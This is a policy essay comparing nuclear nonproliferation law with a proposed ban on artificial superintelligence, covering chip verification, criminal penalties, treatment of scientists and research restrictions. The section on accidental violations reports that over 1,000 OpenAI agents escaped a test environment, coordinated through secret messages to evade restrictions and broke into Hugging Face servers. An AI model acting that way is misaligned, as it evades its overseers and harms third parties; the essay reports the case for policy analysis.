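Biopreparat's history gives reason not to rely on such figures. Even if its workforce averaged only 10,000, its staff had worked about 150,000 person-years before Pasechnik defected. At that rate, a secret project with 1,000 staff would produce one such defector every 150 years on average. Soviet workers could rarely leave the country, many knew only part of the programme, and they had no safe way to report it abroad. A treaty could improve some of these conditions, but it could do least in a closed state, where other governments would have the greatest need for a whistleblower.

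### What governments could use today

Baker used the nuclear record to study whether similar checks could work for AI developed on thousands of specialised chips. He concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, most of the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had overcome. Governments might disclose their data centres, since almost every state has disclosed where its civilian nuclear plants are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where they kept their missiles. States have also let inspectors work near secret centrifuge designs. The IAEA's checks cost about $150 million in 2022, and Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centres would cost a similar amount or less.

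His optimism depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. Nuclear inspections also expanded from a limited system, as the IAEA began with research reactors, extended its checks to all declared facilities, and acquired wider powers to look for secret ones only after it had failed to detect Iraq's weapons programme. If a similar failure allowed a hidden AI project to build ASI, there might be no chance to improve inspections afterwards.

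Progress since 2023 has mostly taken the form of designs and public research. Epoch AI's map and Clymer's software did not exist when Baker wrote. In 2025 he and his colleagues set out six separate layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
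- national intelligence

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Some chips already have security features because customers want protection against hackers. But Baker and colleagues expect a determined government could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. They call for pilot projects and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment.

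A 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls able to resist a capable state that feared being caught. Scher and colleagues, who cited the study, knew of little progress by November 2025 and thought the work would still take that long. Plan A was more hopeful in 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan's monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and estimate that the technology would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If an agreement took effect before the equipment was ready, governments would have to station inspectors at the data centres and switch off any chips whose use they could not verify.

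## Who is punished: companies, officials and scientists

The NPT is directed at facilities and organisations rather than scientists, and inspectors who find a hidden enrichment plant report the government responsible. The national criminal laws that support the treaty also apply to individual scientists. In practice, governments have given some weapons scientists state funerals, imprisoned others and killed others.

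### What international law asks of states

The NPT has no criminal penalties and applies only to states. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that scientists at a government institute had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The government said they had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA still held South Korea responsible for failing to declare the work, because its inspection agreement is with the state.

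The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to pass criminal laws that apply to people and companies on its territory, and to its own citizens abroad. The NPT has no such clause. The UN Security Council partly filled the gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds all UN members, including those that never joined the NPT. Each state must pass laws that prohibit private groups and individuals from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. Each state sets its own penalties.

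Resolution 1540 applies only to people who are not acting under the lawful authority of a state. It covers an engineer who enriches uranium for a terrorist group, but not one who does the same work in a government's secret weapons programme.

A similar resolution on AI would cover more of the relevant work, because private companies build most advanced AI. But a government could exempt a laboratory by hiring the company and calling the project official. An AI agreement would therefore need to bind governments as well as require them to prosecute companies. The MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, does both. It would have states stop dangerous research through legal prohibitions, and other parties would check on them.

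### American criminal law on nuclear weapons

In the United States, section 2122 of Title 42 of the federal code makes it a crime to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, or to make, acquire, possess, transfer or use one, outside the government's authorised programme. The law applies to Americans abroad as well as to people in the United States. Section 2272 punishes violations, attempts and conspiracies with 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million.

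Section 832 of Title 18 makes it a crime to wilfully take part in the nuclear weapons programme of a designated terrorist group or a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism. It also covers anyone who knowingly gives such a programme material support, which includes money, equipment and expert advice. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

"Knowingly" and "wilfully" limit who can be guilty. A person acts knowingly if he is aware of what he is doing. For most federal crimes, he acts wilfully only if he also knows that his conduct is unlawful. During the Second World War, thousands of young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operated the machines that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and their supervisors did not tell them what the machines were for. A worker in a secret programme today who did not know its purpose would not be knowingly helping to develop a weapon, but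 the physicist who designed the machines would be.

These laws punish people for joining in unauthorised work, so a professor can still teach students how fission works, although secrecy law limits what someone with access to classified designs may pass on. Prosecutors can bring charges without finding a facility. In 2010 they charged Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with conspiring to help develop an atomic weapon for Venezuela. His supposed Venezuelan contact was an undercover FBI agent. Mascheroni pleaded guilty to offences including passing on restricted weapons data, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

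The law can also punish engineers whose work has nothing to do with weapons. The Atomic Energy Act forbids Americans to help produce fissile material abroad without permission. Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer, recruited experts to help a Chinese state company with its civilian reactor programme. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to break this rule, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

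### The penalties in the Ban ASI Act

Under the Ban ASI Act, according to Sanders and Casar, any company that tried to violate or circumvent the bans would face the "corporate death penalty", and any person could go to prison for up to 20 years. They call this prison term "similar" to nuclear penalties. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, adds that the maximum would apply only in some cases.

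| Law | Conduct | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272 | Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| 18 U.S.C. 832 | Taking part in or supporting a terrorist group's or listed state's weapons programme | Wilful or knowing | Up to 20 years |
| Ban ASI Act (not enacted) | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a prohibited system | Intentional or reckless | Up to 20 years |

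The sponsors' comparison is accurate for section 832, which has the same 20-year maximum as the bill. It does not fit the main American law against building a nuclear weapon, under which a person convicted of helping to build a bomb would normally face at least 25 years. A judge could also give someone convicted under the bill much less than the maximum.

The bill requires less proof of intent. According to Reason, its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Under the usual American definition, a person is reckless if he knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it. A prosecutor would have to prove only that an executive knew a model might well have a prohibited trait and went ahead without good reason.

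It is less clear how far down a company the prison terms would reach. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* says they are for "the individuals in charge", but the sponsors' summary refers to "persons", which could include a junior programmer or an investor. Some of the people at risk support the bill anyway, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, whose endorsements Cappelletti quotes.

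There is good reason to concentrate punishment on senior staff, who choose what to train and can order more tests or stop a project. Investigators also need junior staff to testify, and a researcher who fears 20 years in prison has a reason to stay silent. A broad offence would still be useful against a senior scientist who designed a prohibited system but held no management post, if prosecutors offered immunity to colleagues who came forward early.

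Gizmodo describes the corporate death penalty as forced shutdown and legal dissolution. American nuclear statutes have no direct equivalent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a company's licence and courts can order it to stop, but the company survives. Stan reported that once the bill's pause ended, companies would also need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. A company that lost its charter would have to stop doing both, even if it continued to exist.

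Dissolution would threaten owners with the loss of their whole investment, so a company could not budget for it as it might for a fine. But it would also hurt innocent employees and customers, and a court could not easily reverse it. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal, and the firm, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, collapsed. Three years later, when the firm was no longer operating, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not properly told the jury that it had to find conscious wrongdoing.

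Closing a company would not remove the model or the knowledge needed to build another. In an ordinary liquidation, creditors can have a company's assets sold, and model weights might be its most valuable asset. The bill would instead have the new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the sponsors' summary. The researchers would still be free to work elsewhere, including abroad.

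### How governments have treated weapons scientists

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment, confessed on television in February 2004 to passing nuclear technology to other countries. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent five years under house arrest, until a court in Islamabad declared him a free man in 2009, though officials still restricted his movements. Pakistan never let American or IAEA investigators question him in person. When he died in 2021, the government gave him a state funeral.

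Many Pakistanis regarded Khan as a national hero for helping to build the country's bomb, and a trial might have revealed how much its generals knew about his sales. Pakistan had also never joined the NPT. In September 2004, after Resolution 1540, it passed an export control law with prison terms of up to 14 years, but the law came too late to apply to what Khan had already done.

Other countries had little more success in punishing Khan and his associates. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for trying to obtain secret centrifuge information. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because the authorities had not served the summons properly. In 2007 a South African court gave Gerhard Wisser, an engineer who had worked with Khan's suppliers, an 18-year sentence but suspended all of it.

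Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave photographs and details of the country's weapons work to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, drugged him and took him back to Israel, where a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He served the whole term, much of it in solitary confinement. Israel has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu was not reporting a breach of it. His case still shows the danger insiders face when they expose a secret project run by their own government. A government hiding an AI project would have the same motive to punish whoever revealed it.

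Governments are much more willing to punish scientists who work for private groups than those who work for the state. Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, made the sarin that its members released on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Japan convicted him of murder and executed him in 2018. A company that trained a banned model against its government's wishes could expect prosecutors to pursue its staff, but a government that wanted the model would be more likely to protect them.

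Paying weapons scientists to do other work can also slow the spread of weapons. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of its weapons scientists faced poverty, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It opened in 1994, and over the next two decades its grants paid tens of thousands of scientists to do civilian research on subjects such as vaccines and reactor safety. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

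Nobody knows how many scientists would have gone abroad without these grants. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that roughly a fifth would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea. Those who had received Western grants were less willing. This supports the programme but does not prove it worked, because scientists who won grants may have differed from the others from the start. A similar American programme also wasted some of its money. Congressional auditors examined 97 of its projects in 2007 and found that more than half of the scientists it paid claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction.

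Grants would appeal less to AI researchers than they did to Soviet physicists. The physicists had lost much of their income, so even a modest grant mattered to them, while leading AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year. A ban would reduce those salaries by ending the work the researchers are paid to do, and governments could then offer them jobs in safety research or in inspecting AI sites. The best time to make these offers would be as soon as the ban took effect, before a country outside the agreement could hire them.

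States have also killed scientists to delay a weapons programme. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers, at least three of them connected with the nuclear programme. In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially claim responsibility. In June 2025, Israel openly killed more nuclear scientists during its strikes on Iran, 14 according to its ambassador to France. One of them was Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived an attack in 2010.

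The Security Council had already sanctioned Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi in 2007, through a resolution that named both men and required states to freeze their assets and report their travel. So even at the international level, governments have acted against individual scientists as well as the facilities where they worked.

Neither the NPT nor the sanctions authorised anyone to kill nuclear scientists. In wartime, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and most lawyers doubt that designing a weapon in a laboratory counts as taking part.

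Israeli officials said that the killings of June 2025 had set Iran's programme back by years, while other observers replied that Iran had trained many other specialists. Fakhrizadeh's death led to weaker inspections. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent and to stop applying the Additional Protocol unless other countries lifted sanctions. Iran began the enrichment in January 2021 and ended the Protocol's wider inspections the following month.

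Only the NPT itself and the ordinary work of inspectors therefore leave scientists alone. Criminal law has always applied to scientists who knowingly help to build a prohibited weapon, though governments rarely use it against those who work for them. Outside powers have sometimes gone well beyond the law, and the killings of Iranian scientists show that governments may attack people as well as buildings and machines. Any treaty that lets its members disrupt ASI projects, as the MIRI draft agreement does, should expressly rule out attacks on researchers.

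### Breaking an AI ban by accident

Nobody builds a nuclear weapon by accident, but an AI developer may not discover what a model can do until after training it, and sometimes not until people have started using it.

In July 2026, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. Gizmodo reported that the agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

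The Ban ASI Act lists the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers as a prohibited trait. If the bill had been in force, OpenAI would have possessed a banned system for nearly two weeks without knowing what its agents had done. Whether it had committed a crime would depend on the state of mind that the law required:

- **Knowledge:** OpenAI would be guilty only if it kept or used the system after learning of the trait.
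- **Recklessness:** It could be guilty earlier if the people responsible had seen warning signs in tests and ignored them.
- **Strict liability:** It would be guilty as soon as the system had the trait, even if nobody could have predicted it.

After such an incident, other companies would also find it harder to say they had not known of the risk. The recklessness standard would therefore become stricter in practice as developers learned more about their models.

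Hernandez, who wants an AI ban to prohibit precise precursors, considers strict liability essential. She argues that a company should be liable once it creates a dangerous system, whatever it intended. She cites European data protection law, European product liability law and American export law as existing examples. European manufacturers must pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if they took every possible care. American companies that supply restricted software without a licence break export law regardless of intent.

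There are also practical arguments for her position. Most of the evidence about what a company knew is inside the company. If guilt depends on knowledge, executives have a reason to avoid asking for tests whose results they might not like, and strict liability removes that reason.

However, her examples don't support imprisoning people without proof of fault. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2023 that regulators can fine a company under the data protection law only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Product liability compensates victims rather than punishing manufacturers, and in most EU countries a manufacturer can avoid it by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer whose model had gained an unforeseeable ability would make the same argument.

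American export law imposes civil fines without proof of intent, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation and carries a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. CoinGeek reported that a separate bill from Senator Hawley would apply the same penalties to people who wilfully broke its restrictions on Chinese AI.

American criminal courts sometimes convict company officials who did not know about a violation. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, because rats had contaminated food in one of its warehouses. His fine was only $250, and the prosecution had to show that he had the authority to prevent or fix the problem. An official would probably not meet that standard if an AI system had a trait that was impossible to detect, because nobody could have fixed it.

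The Supreme Court has been more cautious about convicting people without proof of knowledge when the penalty is severe. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically, which legally made it a machine gun. Its owner said it had never fired automatically while he had it. The court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. Someone who downloads an AI model with a hidden prohibited ability is in much the same position, and the maximum sentence under the Ban ASI Act is twice as long. Congress could write a law that clearly required no proof of knowledge, but given *Staples*, courts would be reluctant to read a vague law that way.

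Critics of strict liability object that it punishes people for what they could not foresee. The threat of punishment cannot make them more careful about a specific danger that nobody knows exists. Supporters can answer that developers know the general danger, since larger models have often had abilities that nobody planned. Similarly, a person who chooses to keep a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, however good the fence. On this view, a company unwilling to accept the risk should not train the model.

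This answer is persuasive for a company that chooses to train a model near the frontier, but much less so for a programmer who downloads a published model or an employee who works on one small part of it. It is also a stronger argument for making the company pay or close than for imprisoning anyone. A workable compromise would hold companies strictly liable, with penalties that could include losing their charter, and imprison only people who acted knowingly or recklessly. That would keep most of the pressure Hernandez wants, because she worries mainly about companies that treat fines as a business cost.

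Strict liability could also discourage companies from testing their models, because finding a prohibited trait would produce evidence of an offence that might otherwise go unnoticed. The law would therefore have to require tests at set points during training and treat missed tests as an offence. It could also protect companies that stopped work and reported a trait promptly. Similarly, American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. The IAEA's board was also lenient with South Korea after it disclosed its laser experiments, and did not refer the case to the Security Council.

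The problem of intent is much smaller for a limit on computation. A company has to reserve thousands of chips and budget for electricity before a large training run, so it can calculate in advance whether the run will exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. A prosecutor could use the company's plans to prove that it knew. A developer might still accidentally break the MIRI draft's separate limit on post-training if it adapted a model whose previous owner had hidden some of the earlier training. The law could prevent most such cases by requiring anyone who passes on a model to include a record of its training.

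## Limits on research and publication

The NPT and the criminal laws on nuclear weapons leave physicists free to study fission and publish the results. Article IV of the treaty affirms every party's right to do nuclear research for peaceful purposes and calls for the fullest possible exchange of scientific information among the parties. Limits on nuclear knowledge come mostly from national secrecy laws, and the United States has an unusually strict one. The MIRI draft agreement, by contrast, would itself ban some kinds of AI research everywhere.

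### Secrecy from the moment of creation

Physicists began to restrict nuclear knowledge before governments did. In February 1939, weeks after news arrived that German chemists had split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard of Columbia University started asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their papers on fission. He failed that year, partly because he could not reach an agreement with the leading French group. By June 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit was running a committee that reviewed fission papers before journals printed them. The journals promised to publish the sensitive ones later with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit for being first.

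Withholding papers may have hindered German work on reactors, as Arvin Quist describes in *Security Classification of Information*. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The secrecy worked because few people could do the research and most of them feared the same enemy. AI companies would find it harder to copy, because their researchers compete for money and prestige.

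After the war, Congress tried to separate science from weapons engineering. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left "basic scientific information" unrestricted and controlled only "related technical information". Legislators could not find a workable line between the two, and the Act they passed in 1946 controlled almost all information about atomic energy.

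The 1954 version of the US Atomic Energy Act, which is still in force, made room for a civilian nuclear industry. It calls the information it protects Restricted Data. According to the US Department of Energy's page *Restricted Data*, the term covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The government can remove information from the category, and the statute (available on govinfo) requires it to keep reviewing what it could safely release.

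Restricted Data is secret as soon as somebody creates it, whereas other American secrets become classified only when an official decides to classify them. Lawyers call this rule "born secret" or "born classified". Quist points out that the government can only declassify such information, since the Act has already classified it. The rule also covers information that does not belong to the government. Read literally, the Act would forbid a professor from publishing a new bomb design worked out alone from textbooks.

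### The Progressive case

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources, interviews and educated guesses, with no access to secret documents. The government offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, but the magazine refused, and in March Judge Robert Warren stopped it from publishing the technical parts.

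The two sides disagreed about whether the design ideas in the article were still secret. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, swore that the public literature did not contain them. Experts for the magazine replied that many competent scientists could probably work them out from public documents. According to *The United States vs. The Progressive*, they added that the basic "secret" took up only eleven lines of the manuscript.

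In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the magazine's article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping publication would seriously damage the freedom of the press, though a later court could correct that, while wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war. He called this a "disparity of risk" and ruled for the government.

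The order restricted more than the article. In a talk archived by the public radio network MPR (1979), the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, complained that he could not confirm or deny what other publications had printed, which made it hard to explain the case to the public. In June, after a researcher found a weapons report with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, the magazine's lawyers asked Judge Warren to lift the order. He heard their arguments in closed court and refused.

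In September a newspaper printed a letter that described the same ideas, and the government dropped the case. *The H Bomb Case* puts the length of the restraint at six months and nineteen days. The article appeared that November, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in MTSU's encyclopedia of free speech law. Because the case ended before an appeal court ruled, American courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows a law to make private ideas secret from birth.

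Supporters of an AI ban argue, much as Warren did, that losing years of useful research to an unnecessary ban would be less harmful than building an uncontrollable ASI, which could kill everyone. But Warren could rely on witnesses who had built hydrogen bombs and knew which ideas mattered. A judge deciding whether a machine learning paper would bring ASI closer would have no such witnesses.

The US government's failure to suppress Howard Morland's article on hydrogen bomb design in 1979 had limited consequences because readers still lacked fissile material and the industry to produce it. If somebody published a method for training a dangerous model on a few chips, however, many readers would already have the chips.

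### Export rules and cryptography

The United States also restricts what its citizens may share with foreigners. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company that shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California is treated as having exported it to China, and may need a licence from the Commerce Department. The rule exempts published information and most university research that scientists intend to publish. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid patent applicants from disclosing or using their inventions. The government has issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone, according to Scher and colleagues.

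Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, was the hardest test of these controls. Until 1996 the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition. When the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program in 1991, users quickly copied it abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Officials allowed the export of a textbook with printed encryption code but refused to license a disk with the same code, although anyone abroad could type the code in from the book. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls, and a federal appeal court had ruled that the First Amendment protects source code.

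Export controls on encryption slowed the spread of strong products, because for several years American companies sold weaker encryption to foreign customers than to Americans. But the controls could not stop the underlying mathematics from spreading. They failed mainly because a competent programmer anywhere could write the software and run it on an ordinary computer. Frontier AI is easier to control as long as it needs thousands of specialised chips.

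### What Articles VIII and IX would restrict

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- better training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation it needs
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the limits on computation
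- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort this work into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and let the division review it. They would prohibit "banned" research, as well as funding, teaching, supervising, hosting or publishing it. Scher and colleagues included these forms of help so that a company could not escape the ban by hiring a researcher in one country to operate chips in another.

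Applied work would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. The draft encourages AI research on medical diagnosis, new drugs, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks. Developers could do medium-sized training runs with approval, but inspectors would check that they used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

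Scher and colleagues write that banning research is normally a bad idea. They still propose a ban because better algorithms would otherwise make the limit of 16 chips far too loose within a few years. The parties could foresee steady progress and adjust the limit, but a sudden discovery might come without warning.

Nuclear inspectors can count fissile material without restricting physicists' research. In AI, however, each good paper can reduce the number of chips needed to violate a ban. The MIRI draft would therefore regulate scientists much more directly than the NPT does, including what they may study, teach and publish. The closest nuclear precedent is the 2015 Iran deal, which barred Iran from some weapons-related modelling, but that restriction applied to one country that had long been under suspicion.

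### Checking on researchers

Under Article IX, each government would have a domestic agency stay in touch with researchers whose work is close to the restricted areas of research, explain the rules to them and punish violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for people who accidentally made a prohibited discovery.

To let governments verify one another's compliance with the research limits, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on closely related ones. A researcher's own government could supervise the interview. The Research Controls division would track whether these researchers changed jobs. The United States and China would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories that had moved into applied work.

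How intrusive this becomes depends on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the announcements or technical papers for six leading models. They estimate that top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, after allowing for firms such as Anthropic that publish no such list. They think only a few hundred of these people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

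Interviewing 5,000 people twice a year would mean about 40 interviews each working day, and interviewing 70,000 that often would mean about 560. An international agency could manage either, but learning something from the answers would be harder.

Suppose 20 of the 70,000 are secretly doing banned research, and interviewers suspect 80 per cent of them and 2 per cent of the others. Their list of suspects would contain 16 guilty people and about 1,400 innocent ones. Investigators could use it to decide whose chip records to examine, but it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence agencies to notice large secret efforts, but concede that a few people with ordinary computers might escape notice.

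### Objections to a research ban

A ban on teaching and publishing would face First Amendment challenges in the United States, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. *The Progressive* case is the nearest precedent for stopping a technical article in peacetime, and no appeal court endorsed the ruling. Courts would probably let Congress limit large experiments on AI chips, since running a data centre is mainly conduct and only incidentally speech. A law against publishing a mathematical proof would be much harder to defend.

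Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by limiting the funding and publication of research, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Limiting funding is the safer first step, because a government that stops paying for a topic does not censor anyone, and few scientists will spend a career on work they cannot fund or discuss at conferences.

The boundaries are also vague. A team that halves the number of scans needed to train a cancer detector is doing applied medical research, which the draft encourages. If the same method works on language models, it also makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train, which the draft restricts. Congress faced this difficulty in 1945 and gave up on protecting basic science. The MIRI draft relies on the Research Controls division to answer researchers' questions and move the boundary when necessary, much as an American agency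 does for nuclear secrets. Prompt rulings would help honest researchers, but cheats could use a detailed list of banned methods to find promising ones. American officials keep many of their guides to nuclear secrets classified for a similar reason.

Much of the knowledge is already public, including the transformer design that Google researchers published in 2017, and no law can withdraw it. The draft bases its computation limits on 2025 algorithms, so the research ban has to stop only later advances. This argument weakens the longer governments wait, because companies keep finding and publishing new methods.

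Critics can also object that a government could use the monitoring of researchers against people it disliked. A Chinese scientist who criticised the Communist Party, for example, might come under investigation for restricted research. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because an ASI that obeyed its makers could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They propose international oversight, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards, and note that governments already conduct extensive surveillance.

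The comparison with a world ruled by the owners of an ASI is persuasive if ASI is close. But it would justify almost any amount of surveillance, so it cannot show how much is necessary. Existing surveillance shows only that governments can watch researchers. Writing limits into the treaty would be a better safeguard. For instance, it could restrict interviews to people who had worked at the frontier and bar governments from using the answers for any purpose outside the treaty.

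### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the US government tried to slow a field of AI research without a treaty or new law. According to a joint statement of 5 December by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and said the public faced no immediate threat from them.

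Officials were more alarmed in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, that they were making much faster progress than expected towards breaking the encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computation. The administration asked them to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

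VandeHei was not sure that every company had agreed. Reuters' sources said that all three had, and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's nearly at a standstill since November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, and they justified the testing by saying it gives defenders time to act.

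The sources also said the NSA was considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see important findings first. Some cryptographers from other countries feared that the US government would classify their work and then bar them from seeing it. That would resemble the "born secret" rule, but Congress has passed no such law for cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements.

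OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was right for the government to make these decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would carry on, and told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If Chinese laboratories were working on the same problem, the pause had used up almost two-thirds of the American lead.

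The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports care in disclosing dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research that produces them (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust today's encryption because experts have spent decades publicly trying to break it. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest hold the same view.

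Her argument from testing does not carry over well to a ban on ASI. When researchers find a weak code, engineers can replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. If researchers found a way to train a dangerous model on a handful of chips, no software update could fix the problem.

Her point about containment applies to AI and is a strong objection to a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues share that concern, so they want China in the agreement from the start.

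The dispute also counts against the common claim that governments cannot stop research. If Reuters' sources are right, American officials nearly stopped work at three of the world's leading AI companies within a few months. They could not do this to programmers with home computers in the 1990s, but the new work is easier to stop because it depends on models and computing power that few companies have.

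But the officials acted in secret, and the public learned of the pause only afterwards. *The Progressive*, by contrast, got a hearing before a judge. VandeHei approves of the government's approach but likens its wider scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime.

### When AI systems do the research

Article IX is based on the assumption that AI research depends on a limited number of specialists whom officials can identify and question. Evidence from 2026 makes that assumption less safe. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weak cryptography while testing what their models could do. Anthropic had also published new mathematical results on another branch of cryptography on 30 November, and Goldwasser reports that it discovered them with AI. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research. When companies believe they could break a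 code by adding computation, the number of mathematicians they employ is no longer their main constraint.

A secret project could then manage with far fewer people. On the assumption used earlier for whistleblowers, replacing a staff of 200 with ten people and many AI agents would cut the yearly chance of exposure from 63 per cent to about 5 per cent. A government could also choose loyal software engineers who were not on any list of AI specialists and had never attended an AI conference, so tracking the careers of well-known researchers would not reveal the project.

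Monitoring people would still have some use, because somebody has to set the AI agents to work, find chips for them and decide what to do with the results. These people can be questioned, punished or persuaded to talk. Automated research also leaves better evidence than human thought does, because AI agents produce text and code that a data centre can store and an inspector can search. Companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, although Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough these checks are.

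Such searches would change the character of the ban, because inspectors would need to tell an agent improving a training algorithm from one fixing a bank's software. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, and that these controls would be more invasive.

Developers could instead build the restriction into the models. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new cryptographic attacks. Under an ASI ban, companies could also train their models to refuse to help with restricted AI research. This could work for models that run only on a company's own servers, but not for models with published weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

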